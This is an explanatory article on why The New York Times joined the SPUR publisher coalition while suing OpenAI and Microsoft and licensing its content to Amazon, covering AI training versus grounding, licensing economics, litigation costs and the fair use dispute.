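# Why The New York Times joined the SPUR publisher coalition while suing OpenAI and licensing to Amazon

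## The Times, the SPUR coalition and how AI systems use news

On 12 October 2026 the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) announced that The New York Times had joined. SPUR is a non-profit group of news publishers that writes common standards for how AI companies use journalism, report that use and pay for it. The Times was then suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its backer Microsoft for copyright infringement, in a case that began in December 2023 and has not reached trial. It was also licensing its work to Amazon under a May 2025 deal that lets Amazon train AI models on Times content and show customers summaries and short excerpts of it.

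The newspaper is asking a court to rule that some AI companies took its work unlawfully, while it sells the use of that work to another and helps rival publishers write the terms on which any AI company might buy. In the Times' brief explanation of how these fit together, Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, its head of strategic partnerships, said that protecting intellectual property and advancing technology "can and must co-exist", and that the Times wanted standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". Tobitt (2026), in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*, reported the statement for the trade publication Press Gazette. The statement explains why the Times wants common rules, but not why a publisher with its own contract and its own lawsuit should need them.

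### Training and grounding

An AI company can use a news article in two technically very different ways, and people often confuse them. To illustrate the difference, suppose the Times reports that the ferry operator at Port Ansel, a fictional harbour town, falsified eleven safety inspections. The reporting took five months, and no other outlet has the story.

AI companies collect training text with crawlers, which are programs that visit web pages automatically. A crawler copies the ferry story to the company's servers, where other software removes the menus and advertisements and adds the remaining text to an enormous collection of documents. The software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the model. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next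 token. Given the words "the operator falsified eleven safety", an early version might assign a high probability to "violations" and a low one to "inspections". The article has "inspections", so the training procedure adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make "inspections" more likely next time. It repeats this process for trillions of tokens.

Training on a news story slightly adjusts a great many numbers in the model. Every other document adjusts them too, and the changes mix together, so the finished model contains no separate file holding the article. A single article usually has only a faint effect, while a fact repeated in hundreds of articles has a strong one. If a passage occurs many times in the training data, the model may reproduce it almost word for word.

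This makes it hard to put a price on the use. No cheap and reliable method can determine how much of a model's answer came from the ferry story. The company also can't easily remove the story, since the surest method is to retrain the model without it, which is very expensive. Training ends some time before the model's public release, and a story published after training ends has no effect on the model's numbers. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on selected material, works by the same mechanism.

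Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation, happens after training, when a user asks a question. The morning after the Times publishes its article, a user asks an AI assistant whether the Port Ansel ferries are safe. The model finished training months earlier, so it learned nothing about the inspections. The assistant runs a search, fetches the article from the newspaper's site or a stored copy, and places passages from it in the model's context, the text the model uses to generate its answer. Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content* describes grounding as this loading step. The model then produces three sentences on the eleven falsified inspections, perhaps with a link to the Times. This process doesn't change the model itself, so if the user asks again without the article in the context, the answer will not include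 the inspections.

Grounding is far easier to count than training. A computer can log when the system fetched the ferry story, which answer used it, whether a link was displayed and whether the user clicked it. Grounding also competes more directly with the article, because someone who asks about the ferries can get the answer without visiting the Times.

Publishers can already see some of this traffic because their websites record crawlers' visits, but visits are a poor measure of use. If the AI company keeps a stored copy, one visit to the ferry story may supply ten thousand answers. David Buttle, SPUR's co-founder, said in June that AI companies were relying more on such offline stores and that payment should depend on how many times an answer shows the content to a user. In *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, Tobitt (2026) quotes him comparing each of these displays to an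 impression in digital advertising, which is one display of one advertisement.

SPUR objects to AI companies using journalism without paying for it. Its *Frequently asked questions* says journalism is taken without permission for training, for fine-tuning and "to ground generative AI models in real time". SPUR's first standard is narrower. The Content Telemetry Standard is a common format for AI systems to report their use of content to publishers, and it concentrates on what happens after a system has taken the content in, according to Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?*. The stages that Press Gazette lists from the draft run from retrieval to the user's click and do not include training. Publishers that want payment for training have to seek it another way.

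### How SPUR grew

Five British news organisations launched SPUR in February 2026: the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News. Their leaders wrote an open letter to media executives worldwide, which InPublishing's *The Guardian joins coalition* prints in full. They wrote that AI developers had drawn their material from journalism that was "scraped, copied and reused with no common standards to enable permission or payment". They proposed to develop shared standards, make licensing easier, find the gaps in the technical tools that protect intellectual property, and work with technology companies and policymakers, but they did not propose litigation.

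SPUR's published aims do not oblige its members to defend one another, although Press Gazette began calling the group a "Nato for news". SPUR also does not sell licences or negotiate for anyone.

SPUR's founders clearly wanted members from outside Britain. *Mediahuis joins 'NATO for news' AI licensing group SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that Mediahuis, a news publisher based in Belgium, became the sixth founding member in May. On 3 June, at the World News Media Congress in Marseille, SPUR announced 30 new members, including seven Canadian media organisations and the French group CMA Media, which joined as another founding member.

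The Times' publisher, Arthur Gregg Sulzberger, had spoken at the same congress two days before, saying that "tech giants strip-mine news websites" for training data. Arab News' *Western media join forces to confront AI challenges* covered his speech alongside SPUR's expansion. The Times was not in the June group, and joined four months later. The first American founding member was the Associated Press, the news agency, which joined around the end of June. InPublishing's *The Associated Press joins the SPUR Coalition as founding member* stresses the agency's long experience selling news to other organisations, which is presumably part of what the other founders wanted from it.

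SPUR's largest expansion so far came in October, when its new members included the Times, Agence France-Presse, The Economist, The Atlantic, ITV News and The Observer. In *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, Granger (2026) found the smaller names more interesting: Blog Preston, a local news site in the north of England; the defence think tank RUSI; Japan's national newspaper association; and the Independent Community News Network, which represents 120 small publishers.

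The Times was one of more than 40 new members, which together brought SPUR's total to more than 80, in over 20 countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*, reports this correctly. Some reports have the Times joining a group of 40, probably because of a Reuters wire story. The Straits Times' version, *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026), opens with the Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joining "more than 40 publishers in a coalition". A reader could fairly take that to mean 40 existing members, though the next paragraph gives the total of more than 80.

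SPUR put its membership at 37 in June, and adding October's figure of a little over 40 new members gives roughly 80. But the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*, from the summer, already gives a figure of almost 60, and 40 more would have made about 100. The October figure therefore probably includes publishers that had joined since June and that SPUR had not yet announced.

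Not all of SPUR's 80 members are publishers. Thirteen of the new names in its June list are trade bodies and similar associations, such as the European Publishers Council and the News/Media Alliance in the United States. These associations extend the coalition's reach well beyond 80 titles, but they also mean that fewer than 80 members have a newspaper or news site of their own to license.

### Money, membership classes and the Times' place

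Members fund SPUR. When it published its FAQ, around June, the initial founders had paid for everything, and fees from other members were to add to that. In the summer, SPUR was still completing the legal framework for its planned non-profit body, so for at least its first several months it was a joint project of its founders, not a separate legal entity.

SPUR has four classes of member, which Tobitt set out in June. Founding members pay the highest fees and sit on the board. Standard members are publishers that are full members without a board seat. Associate members pay a nominal fee, either because they are small or because they want to show support "without making a full commitment". Affiliates are organisations that represent publishers.

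The Times is almost certainly not a founding member. Tobitt's October report names Mediahuis, the Associated Press and CMA Media as the founding members added since the launch, and lists the Times with the other new members. Five weeks later DMGT, which owns the Daily Mail, joined the board. *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers* (Owen, 2026) lists the other board members as the Financial Times, Guardian, Telegraph, BBC, Sky News, Mediahuis and Associated Press. The Times's absence from that list is consistent with Tobitt's report, although the list may be incomplete because it also omits CMA Media, whose deputy chief executive had spoken in June of joining "at board level".

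Since the affiliate class is for representative bodies, the Times must be either a standard or an associate member. Standard membership seems more likely, given the company's size and its talk of helping to develop the standards, but large publishers can also be associates, and Press Gazette joined as one. Either way, the Times pays less than the founders and has no seat on the board that runs SPUR, so its stake in the coalition is smaller than the October headlines suggested.

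Some large publishers doubt that even this much is worth having. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of the French newspaper Le Monde, which has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, told the Marseille congress that he did not understand what SPUR could do for a publisher that already dealt directly with the platforms, and that acting collectively can leave a company "less agile, less powerful". Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, said at the same event that several of SPUR's founders also have AI deals. He said they were "organisations that can get deals" without the coalition but created it for the sake of the whole industry. His reply shows that SPUR is not just for publishers that can't get their own deals, but it is less clear that it answers Dreyfus, who was asking what Le Monde would get for its fee. The same question applies to the Times, which also had a deal before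 it joined.

### The commercial pressure

Grounding in particular is a pressing concern for publishers because search engines now do it on a huge scale. A person searching for the Port Ansel ferries would once have seen a headline and clicked on it. The same search may now return a finished answer above the links. If the person doesn't click through, the publisher loses the advertising on that visit and the chance to sell a subscription.

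Google's organic search referrals, meaning clicks from its unpaid results, to more than 2,500 websites fell 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025. The Straits Times gives the figure in its story on SPUR, citing a Reuters Institute report that used data from Chartbeat, a company that measures web traffic. The figure does not separate the effect of AI answers from other changes in search or in readers' habits, and an average over 2,500 sites does not show how The New York Times fared. A publisher that relies mainly on subscriptions will also not lose income in proportion to its lost search traffic. The decline is still bad for nearly any publisher that gives articles to search engines in exchange for visitors, and it partly explains why more than 40 organisations joined SPUR within a few months.

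Publishers have mostly responded one company at a time. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, describes the choice as "sign or sue". By Tobitt's count, OpenAI had signed around 20 licensing deals with publishers by October and faced a similar number of lawsuits. USA Today and several of its sister papers sued it that month. The Times is one of the few publishers that have done both. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 and the AI search company Perplexity in 2025, and its only AI licence is with Amazon.

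## The Times' case for suing, licensing and joining at once

Meredith Kopit Levien, the Times' chief executive, said in spring 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with New York Times CEO Meredith Kopit Levien* that suing AI companies and making deals with them are "of a piece", because both are ways of insisting that high-quality journalism deserves payment. She had told her staff much the same a year earlier, when the Times signed with Amazon. Her note, quoted in the Times' own story on the deal (syndicated as Deccan Herald's *The Times and Amazon announce an AI licensing deal*), said the company would make sure its work was properly valued "whether through commercial deals or through the enforcement of our intellectual property rights".

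The Times has never published its whole argument in one place, but its interviews, a speech and its short statement on joining SPUR roughly outline it. The Times holds that AI companies need its consent for any use of its work and must pay for it. A publisher that can't refuse permission can't set a price, so the Times sues companies that use its work without asking. It licenses its work where the terms suit it. It joined SPUR, which is writing some of the general rules, because it doesn't want technology companies to write them alone. Its executives have stated most of this outright, but the point about refusal and price is inferred from something its publisher said, and nearly everything about why the Times needs SPUR in particular is also inferred.

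### Consent and payment

The Times' publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, gave the longest statement of the case in a speech in Marseille in June. In *A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*, he accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He said AI models need talented people, computing power, energy and data, and that companies pay for the first three but take the data, which is often other people's copyrighted work, for nothing. He put private AI investment in the United States at nearly $350 billion in 2025 and estimated that less than half of 1% of it, or less than $1.75 billion, goes to the people who made the data. He based that estimate on the few deals whose size has become public.

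The comparison shows that AI companies could afford to pay, but it is a much weaker argument that they owe anything. A chip running in one data centre can't also run in another, and an engineer who works for OpenAI isn't working for Google, but when an AI company copies the Port Ansel ferry story, the Times still has it. The Times stands to lose customers instead, and the effect on its market is one factor a US court weighs in deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use and therefore lawful. Sulzberger said the companies were violating "settled law", but the Times is asking a court to decide how that law applies to AI.

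Kopit Levien gives more weight to the loss of customers. In the Stratechery interview, she said the Times sued because the companies "stole our stuff", used it without permission or fair payment, and built products that compete with the Times. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether training or the AI systems' answers worried her more. She didn't choose, and said the Times wants fair payment for its work "used in any way" and control over that use. So the Times claims a right to refuse both training and grounding, and it doesn't accept that paying for one entitles a company to the other for free.

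### Why a willing seller goes to court

Sulzberger came closest to explaining the link between lawsuits and prices when he advised other publishers to deal carefully. He said the tech companies have extraordinary leverage because "they have already taken your content and intend to use it regardless".

An example with invented figures shows why that matters. Suppose a year's use of Times articles is worth $50 million to an AI company and costs the Times $12 million in lost subscriptions and advertising. A licence at any price between the two would leave both sides better off. But suppose the company can copy the articles anyway and expects to pay only $5 million in legal fees and damages. It will pay no more than that for permission. The Times loses its $12 million whether it signs or not, so even a $5 million fee is better than nothing. If a court ruled that the company needed permission,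 the company would have to pay the Times' price, which would be above $12 million, or do without the articles. Even an undecided lawsuit helps the Times, because it raises the amount the company expects copying to cost.

A licence can include a live feed, clean text and articles from behind the paywall as well as permission to copy, and an AI company may pay for those extras even if the law lets it copy whatever it can reach. OpenAI seems to have taken a similar view in 2023. The Times said in its complaint that it had spent months trying to negotiate with OpenAI and Microsoft without reaching an agreement. OpenAI replied publicly in January 2024 that the talks had been going well until 19 December, eight days before the Times sued, and had centred on showing Times content in ChatGPT with attribution. It also said it had told the Times that no single source, the Times included, contributed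 much to training its models.

The two sides disagree about how close they were to a deal, and neither has published the offers. If OpenAI's account is right, it was willing to pay to display the Times' work but saw little reason to pay to train on it. A publisher with no power to refuse training would have had little chance of changing OpenAI's mind, so the lawsuit would be a way to continue the negotiation. That reading fits what Sulzberger said about leverage, although the Times describes the suit as a defence of its rights and of journalism generally.

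The Times also contacted Perplexity before suing it in December 2025. EMARKETER's *The New York Times, Amazon deal signals shift toward paid AI licensing* reports that the Times had sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist demand by the time of the Amazon deal. Perplexity answers questions using material it finds on the web, so this case is largely about grounding. Sulzberger accused the company of defying the norm against secretly scraping websites that forbid it. The case was still open in June 2026, when Kopit Levien said she was confident of winning both it and the OpenAI suit. Asked in Axios' *NYT CEO confident in legal battles against OpenAI/Microsoft, Perplexity* (2026) what the Times would do if it lost, she said it had worked hard to build "resilience" to changes in technology. This suggests that the company expects to survive a defeat, but she didn't say how it would then get paid for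 training.

The Times can block AI tools with software, but that may not remove the need to sue. In November Kopit Levien told investors that the company can permit, restrict or block particular automated tools, as reported by Owen (2026), in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*. She was answering a question about subscribers using AI agents to negotiate subscription prices, not about training. Blocking works best on software that identifies itself and follows the publisher's rules. Sulzberger cited research in which about 30% of scrapes by AI bots violated a website's explicit restrictions, and some of the material they took was behind paywalls. Blocking also does nothing about articles that a company copied years ago.

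### The Amazon licence

The Times announced the Amazon agreement on 29 May 2025. It covers news articles, NYT Cooking's recipes and The Athletic's sports coverage. The agreement lets Amazon train its own models on this material and use summaries and excerpts to answer customers' questions in real time across its products and services, including the voice assistant Alexa. The Times left out Wirecutter, its product-recommendation site. When asked why, a spokesperson said only that Amazon and Wirecutter "have a longstanding relationship", according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025).

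A plausible commercial reason for leaving Wirecutter out is that the site earns commissions when readers follow its links and buy something. If Alexa announced Wirecutter's top pick for a vacuum cleaner, the customer could buy it without using its link, and the Times would lose the commission. Neither company has given this reason, but it would fit with Wirecutter's other troubles. Owen notes that the site is looking for income beyond commissions as AI reduces its search traffic.

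The agreement runs for several years, but neither company has published its exact length or price. The Wall Street Journal later put the fee at $20 million to $25 million a year, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. That would be nearly 1% of the Times' total revenue in 2024, according to a Journal comparison that GeekWire repeated.

The Times' accounts are consistent with the lower figure. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue from "affiliate, licensing and other" sources was $68.5 million, up from $63.6 million a year earlier, before the Amazon deal. The New York Times Company (2026) attributed the rise mainly to licensing. The $4.9 million increase is close to the $5 million a quarter that a $20 million annual fee would add if Amazon paid it evenly. The match may be partly coincidence, because the same line includes Wirecutter's commissions and the older business of licensing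 articles to other publications.

Licensing revenue rose again in the third quarter, but this rise is harder to explain in the same way because the Amazon deal was already running in the 2025 quarter used for comparison. Amazon's payments may have gone up, or the Times may have sold more ordinary licences. A second, unannounced AI licence would also explain the rise, but there is no other public evidence of one. In October, Tobitt counted Amazon as the only AI licence, and Owen's report on the November results mentions neither a new AI customer nor a change in Amazon's terms.

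Kopit Levien told Stratechery that the Times looks for deals that offer fair and lasting payment, give it control over how its work is used, and fit its strategy of having direct relationships with readers. She thinks every publisher should have such payment and control, while the strategy is the Times' own. The Amazon deal meets these criteria moderately well.

Sulzberger said the Times published nearly half a million works in 2025, including articles, photographs, videos and podcasts, and that producing them cost more than $2 billion, or over $4,000 each. Amazon's reported fee comes to $40 or $50 per work. The fee doesn't need to cover the full cost, because the Times also sells the same work to subscribers and advertisers, and Amazon's licence doesn't include everything the Times publishes. But Sulzberger urged publishers to ask whether a payment is "anything close to fair value", and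 no one outside the two companies knows whether the Times thought Amazon's was.

The licence gives the Times real control over grounding. When the contract ends, Amazon can stop fetching articles, and Alexa's answers will no longer draw on them. Training is harder to undo. The Times could keep its future reporting out of Amazon's future models by declining to renew, but the models Amazon had already trained would presumably stay in use. The companies haven't said whether the contract requires Amazon to retire them.

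The weakest part of the Times' case is how the Amazon license fits its own strategy. Sulzberger told publishers to be "a destination first" and warned them against letting AI platforms stand between a newspaper and its readers. A customer who asks a kitchen speaker about the Port Ansel ferries and hears that the operator falsified eleven inspections has little reason to visit the Times. Deccan Herald reports that excerpts will carry attribution and a link in "some instances", which implies that in others they won't. The Times hasn't explained the choice, but it may have judged that short summaries on Amazon's devices would lose it few subscribers, or that they would introduce it to new ones.

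Amazon hasn't given its reasons either, and declined to comment beyond the statement the Times had issued. The Times' report on the deal described Amazon as playing catch-up in AI, and a company in that position might well pay to get reliable material and avoid lawsuits when its larger rivals would not.

### What the lawsuits cost

The Times has reported its spending on generative AI lawsuits separately since the first quarter of 2024. Owen puts the total through September 2026 at $36.7 million. Subtracting the spending for the first three quarters of 2025 and of 2026 leaves $13.8 million for all of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025 combined. The 2026 figures come from the company's first-quarter results, PPC Land (2026) and Owen, and the 2025 figures come from the same company results, PPC Land and TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*.

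| Period | AI litigation cost before tax |
|---|---|
| All of 2024, plus October to December 2025 | $13.8 million |
| January to March 2025 | $4.4 million |
| April to June 2025 | $3.5 million |
| July to September 2025 | $2.4 million |
| January to March 2026 | $4.2 million |
| April to June 2026 | $4.6 million |
| July to September 2026 | $3.8 million |
| **Total** | **$36.7 million** |

The Times spent $12.6 million on AI litigation in the first nine months of 2026, up from $10.3 million in the same months of 2025. The company's figures cover "certain lawsuits" over generative AI, so those since December 2025 probably include the Perplexity case as well as the OpenAI case, though press reports usually describe the spending as the cost of the OpenAI case.

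They are also higher than the figures the Times' leaders gave in June. Sulzberger spoke of "over 20 million dollars" and Kopit Levien of $20 million, but the accounts already showed $28.3 million by the end of March. Sulzberger may have been counting the OpenAI suit alone. Either way, the higher total strengthens his point that most news organisations can't afford this kind of litigation.

If Amazon pays evenly through the year, its reported licensing fee would have brought the Times between $15 million and $19 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than the paper's lawsuits against AI companies cost over the same months. There is no sign that the Times uses the fee to pay for the lawsuits.

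Both sums are small compared with the cost of the journalism. Sulzberger puts that cost at over $2 billion a year, and at that rate the Amazon fee would cover about four days. His figure must include much besides reporting, since The New York Times Company's quarterly results show total operating costs of only $2.39 billion for 2025. The company's cost of revenue, which includes journalists' pay, was about $337 million a quarter in the first half of 2025, or $1.35 billion a year at that rate. The Amazon fee is less than 2% of even that smaller sum.

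The Times took in $407.9 million from digital subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land. A 1.5% fall in that income would cancel out the Amazon fee, even at the top of the reported range. The Times therefore has far more to lose from AI products that replace subscriptions than it has so far gained from selling licences, which may be why Kopit Levien talks about competing products as well as payment. It would also explain why the Times might turn down a fee that a publisher with few subscribers would gladly accept.

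So far the damage is hard to see in the company's results. Digital subscription revenue was 16.4% higher in that quarter than a year before. The Times might have grown faster without AI, but Sulzberger's warnings of decline still fit the industry better than his own newspaper. He conceded as much in Marseille, where he told publishers that even if things felt fine now, the early swells could be the sign of a tsunami.

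### Why join SPUR as well

The Times had a contract and two lawsuits of its own, so it could have left common standards to others. Tobitt published Grossman-Cohen's three-sentence statement on joining in full. Besides her remarks about intellectual property and technology platforms, she said that AI products need high-quality journalism to work and that the Times will help SPUR develop "robust standards and protections for copyrighted content". She did not mention the lawsuits or Amazon. The only motive the Times has stated is that it wants publishers to have a say in the rules.

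In his speech, Sulzberger advised publishers to defend their work by standing up for their rights, making deals carefully, lobbying legislators and joining together. He didn't mention SPUR. By joining together he meant supporting one another's lawsuits with amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders to a case submit to the court), being active in trade associations, and allying with the music industry and other creative trades. These activities are closer to campaigning than to writing technical standards.

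Sulzberger's requests to legislators are closer to SPUR's work. He wants laws that require AI companies to identify their bots and to tell news organisations when and how AI systems use their articles. Under SPUR's Content Telemetry Standard, AI companies would report such use voluntarily. A publisher that wants such a law but doesn't expect one soon has a good reason to help draft a voluntary version.

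Other reasons are guesswork, but a plausible one is that the Times needs a way to check how its licensed work is used. If a future licence pays per answer, the Times will need to know how many answers used its work, and it would struggle to verify a count that an AI company produced itself and reported in its own format. Nothing public indicates that Amazon pays this way, and a fixed annual fee doesn't depend on counting. A record of what Alexa used would still help the Times judge whether $20 million was a good price before it agreed to another deal.

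The other has to do with what rival publishers do. Copyright protects the wording of the ferry story but not the fact that the operator falsified the inspections. Within hours other outlets will report that fact in their own words, some on free sites, and an AI company that won't pay the Times can base its answer on their coverage. The Times' power to refuse is therefore worth more if its rivals also expect reports and payment from AI companies than if they give their versions away. This may be the best answer to the Le Monde chief executive's question in Marseille about what SPUR can do for a publisher that already makes its own deals. However, a publisher can join SPUR and still let AI companies use its work for nothing.

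Kopit Levien said in the Stratechery interview that the Times was fighting for the whole industry as well as itself. SPUR fits that claim better than the Amazon contract does, because the contract pays only the Times, while a common standard could also be of some use to local news sites that AI companies will never approach for a deal. Sulzberger acknowledged that AI companies have offered many smaller publishers nothing, and he doubted that even large publishers' licence fees would make up for their lost readers.

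### The charge of inconsistency

The Times can easily look inconsistent because it is suing OpenAI for training on its articles and using them in answers, while letting Amazon do both. A critic might conclude that the Times doesn't object to the practice and is only holding out for money.

Other publishers are open to the same charge. News Corp has a five-year deal with OpenAI and sued Perplexity, as Axios pointed out when the Times' Amazon deal became public. The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico's owner, Axel Springer, have agreements with OpenAI and were suing Cohere, another AI developer. These publishers licensed to the best-known AI company and sued smaller ones. The Times is suing the best-known company, which makes the contrast between its lawsuit and its licensing more conspicuous.

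Amazon asked for permission and paid. A landlord can let one flat and still consistently evict a squatter from another. Kopit Levien has always put her complaint in these terms, telling Axios in June that the AI companies "used it without our permission". If the Times objects to the lack of consent and payment, a contract that provides both is consistent with its lawsuit, and the simple charge of contradiction fails.

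It also doesn't matter much that the Times is holding out for money, since owners are entitled to do that. The harder question is whether the Times owns what it wants to be paid for. The consent reply assumes that it does, but copyright has never covered every use of a book or an article. If training turns out to be fair use, OpenAI was no more a squatter than someone who reads a newspaper in a library. Amazon's decision to pay doesn't settle the question, because a cautious company will often pay to avoid a lawsuit it might have won.

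The reply is also weaker against the broader case that Sulzberger made in Marseille. Much of his speech was about harm to the public. He cited European Broadcasting Union research which found that AI assistants misrepresent the news in nearly half of their answers, and he warned that readers never reach the organisation that did the reporting. A licence doesn't fix either problem. An assistant can still garble a licensed story, and a listener who is content with a licensed summary still doesn't visit the Times' website. The fee may help to pay for more reporting, which is a real public benefit, but a small one because the fee is under 2% of the cost. The Times could argue that a contract lets it set conditions on accuracy and attribution. It may have set such conditions with Amazon, but the published terms mention only the occasional link.

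Consent also doesn't explain whom the Times has chosen to sue. Sulzberger criticised Meta for training on a library of pirated books and Google for answering questions with other people's content. He also said that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had been unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses. But the Times' suits are against OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The Times is also a customer of Anthropic, and Kopit Levien said in the Stratechery interview that it had just given its product engineers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Amazon, the Times' one licensee, had invested $4 billion in Anthropic by the time it signed the licensing deal.

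The Times' approach is not exactly hypocritical. Lawsuits are slow and cost millions of dollars a year, so even the Times has to choose whom to sue, and a win against OpenAI would put pressure on every other company that trains on news. A newspaper can also buy a useful tool from a firm whose conduct it dislikes. But the principle that every use needs consent and payment applies to Google, Meta and Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, and the Times has not said why it enforces it against only some of them.

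## The fair use dispute between the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft

Sidney Stein, a federal district judge in Manhattan, is now considering whether the Times has the right to charge OpenAI for training on its articles. If training on news articles is fair use, OpenAI never needed permission. Judges weigh four statutory factors to decide whether copying was fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. The first and fourth usually matter most. Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI and Microsoft have to prove it.

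### From the complaint to the motions

The Times sued on 27 December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI over books. On 4 April 2025, Judge Stein dismissed some of the Times' claims and let the main ones proceed. OpenAI's running timeline of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, says the ruling left fair use as the main issue.

In the same month, a federal panel sent a dozen similar suits to Stein's court so that one judge could manage them together (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The Times is now one of five news plaintiffs, along with the Daily News group of eight newspapers, the technology and games publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. Book authors' suits are before the same judge on a parallel track.

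On 6 August 2026 Stein dismissed more claims in the Times and Ziff Davis cases. OpenAI presents this as proof that both cases fail under scrutiny, but doesn't name the dismissed claims. The Times filed a revised complaint two weeks later. The central disputes clearly survived, since all sides were soon writing long briefs about them. Those disputes concern copying for training, copying live web pages to answer questions, and removing copyright notices.

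On 4 September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news plaintiffs each asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on issues where the important facts are not in real dispute. The publishers and OpenAI filed their opposing briefs on 23 October. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) had predicted a ruling "in the coming months" and a possible trial in 2027. Both defendants have asked for oral argument, but by early December there was no public report of a hearing date or a decision.

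### The case that training is fair

Much of OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its motion in the news cases, relies on the rule that copyright doesn't protect facts. The Supreme Court has held that hard work in gathering facts doesn't turn them into property, so the months the Times spent on the Port Ansel story don't give it ownership of what it found. By OpenAI's reasoning, a chatbot that reports the findings in new words takes nothing that belongs to the Times.

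The rule doesn't fully cover training, though. OpenAI's software copied whole articles, including their wording, before a model could learn from them, and that copying needs its own defence. OpenAI says it copied for a new purpose, which courts call transformative use. The Times wrote its articles for people to read, while OpenAI copied them to extract general patterns of language and facts about the world so that a model could write new text. OpenAI also designed the models not to show users the originals.

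The precedent that helps OpenAI most is Authors Guild v. Google, a 2015 decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Stein. Google had scanned entire books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The court held that this was fair use because the search tool served a new purpose and the snippets revealed too little to replace a book. It added that some lost sales were not enough to defeat fair use, and that a sale lost because a snippet supplied a historical fact generally didn't count, since authors don't own facts.

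That last point is a serious obstacle for the publishers, but the rest of the precedent applies less well to chatbots. Google's tool showed people which books contained a phrase, and anyone who wanted to read further still needed the book, whereas a chatbot's answer is often all a user wants.

OpenAI also relies on two California decisions from June 2025, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, in which judges found that training on books was fair use. The judge in Bartz called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Neither decision binds a New York court. According to Axios, the Times told Stein that the plaintiffs in those cases hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their books, while the Times can show that AI outputs compete with its journalism. Microsoft made its own fair use motion over the model behind its Copilot assistant, according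 to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

OpenAI argues that the second fair use factor favours copying because news is published and highly factual. Its examples include a page of sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. These suit its argument, but they are weak evidence about investigations or restaurant reviews, where much of the value is in the writing.

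### The Justice Department's support

The US government supports OpenAI's position on training. It isn't a party to the case, but federal law lets it give its views to any court without asking permission, and it did so in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). The document is dated 1 September, though some press reports date the filing to 3 September.

The department's policy argument is that compulsory licence fees would leave training to the richest technology companies, subsidise "old mainstream media companies" and help foreign rivals that ignore American copyright. Its main legal argument is that Stein must judge each use of an article separately, treating training as one use and the model's later answers as another. The department concedes that an answer which reconstructs an article may not be transformative, but says this has no bearing on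 training, because a training copy reveals nothing to the public. It compares training to the young Joan Didion typing out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, which did not oblige her to pay him each time she later published something.

The department doesn't apply this separation evenly. It excludes the harm that a model's answers might do, yet it counts in training's favour the stories, songs and scientific work that people produce with those answers. Training judged apart from the answers has hardly any public benefit either. The law professor Matthew Sag, who also thinks training is highly transformative, avoids this inconsistency. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) states in a heading that courts should measure transformativeness "by outputs under realistic conditions". On that approach, how often ChatGPT repeats articles also affects whether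 training counts as transformative.

OpenAI quoted both filings in a 30 October post, "Fair use benefits everyone", which collected excerpts from 20 briefs and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the post mentions none of the briefs supporting the publishers. Those came from film and music bodies and newspaper associations. PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) that a group of AI startups also backed the publishers. The post is a useful guide to the arguments for fair use, but OpenAI chose which briefs to include, so their number doesn't indicate how Stein will rule.

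### The publishers' answer on purpose

The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft had no new purpose in copying their articles, because the companies used them to supply news to readers, as the articles already did. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the publishers' 76-page October brief, which relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith. The court held there that licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph he had worked from, so the foundation needed a justification for the copying beyond having added something new.

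The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft have no such justification, because the companies' own experts admit that the models could have generalised without news content. The admission helps show that the copying was unnecessary, but it also supports OpenAI's 2024 statement that no single source contributed much to its models. A publisher that stresses how little the models needed its articles will find it harder to argue later that the articles were worth a great deal.

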